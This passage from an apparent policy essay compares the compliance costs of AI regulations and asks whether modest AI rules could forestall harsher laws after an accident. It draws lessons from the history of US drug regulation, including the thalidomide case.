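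The estimated burden on each company is similar. The Californian estimates are 120 hours for a risk assessment and 240 to 360 hours for the changes to automated decisions, compared with 333 hours for each developer under the federal rule. The totals differ because the Californian rules might apply to between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses. These are forecasts of paperwork, so they don't show how many businesses would give up on AI.

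Use rules may be especially expensive for small firms. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one high-risk AI system would cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. A startup that sells a hiring tool might struggle more to pay that than a frontier developer would to pay €1.4 million. Even so, development rules aren't a substitute for use rules, because the two address different harms.

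Supporters also argue that clear rules can speed up adoption. A hospital might buy a medical app sooner if an independent reviewer had examined the model inside it. The Future Society reported a related concern in 2023, that companies would build fewer products on models without guarantees about how those models behave. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

In drug regulation, Peltzman considered whether independent approval might make patients and doctors trust new drugs more, and so encourage companies to develop more of them. Instead, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he found no strong evidence that each one sold better than before. Approval may still have spared patients some bad drugs. A disclosure rule might do better, because it could inform customers without keeping products off the market.

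The remaining argument is that a serious accident could lead to a much harsher law, so modest rules now may protect progress later. American drug law gives two examples. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a lethal solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. According to Philipson and Sun, public outcry led Congress to require approval for new drugs the following year. In 1961 and 1962, reports emerged that European women who had taken thalidomide were giving birth to deformed babies. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 drug law without these reports.

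Two examples from one industry don't show a general pattern, and other accidents may have led to no new law. Congress has not yet passed a harsher AI law in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

The thalidomide case is also less reassuring for developers than the argument suggests. The FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the older, milder law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Congress passed a stricter law anyway, and its main new requirement was proof that drugs work, which had little to do with thalidomide's danger. A modest AI law might likewise prevent an accident in the United States without protecting American developers from the reaction to an accident abroad.
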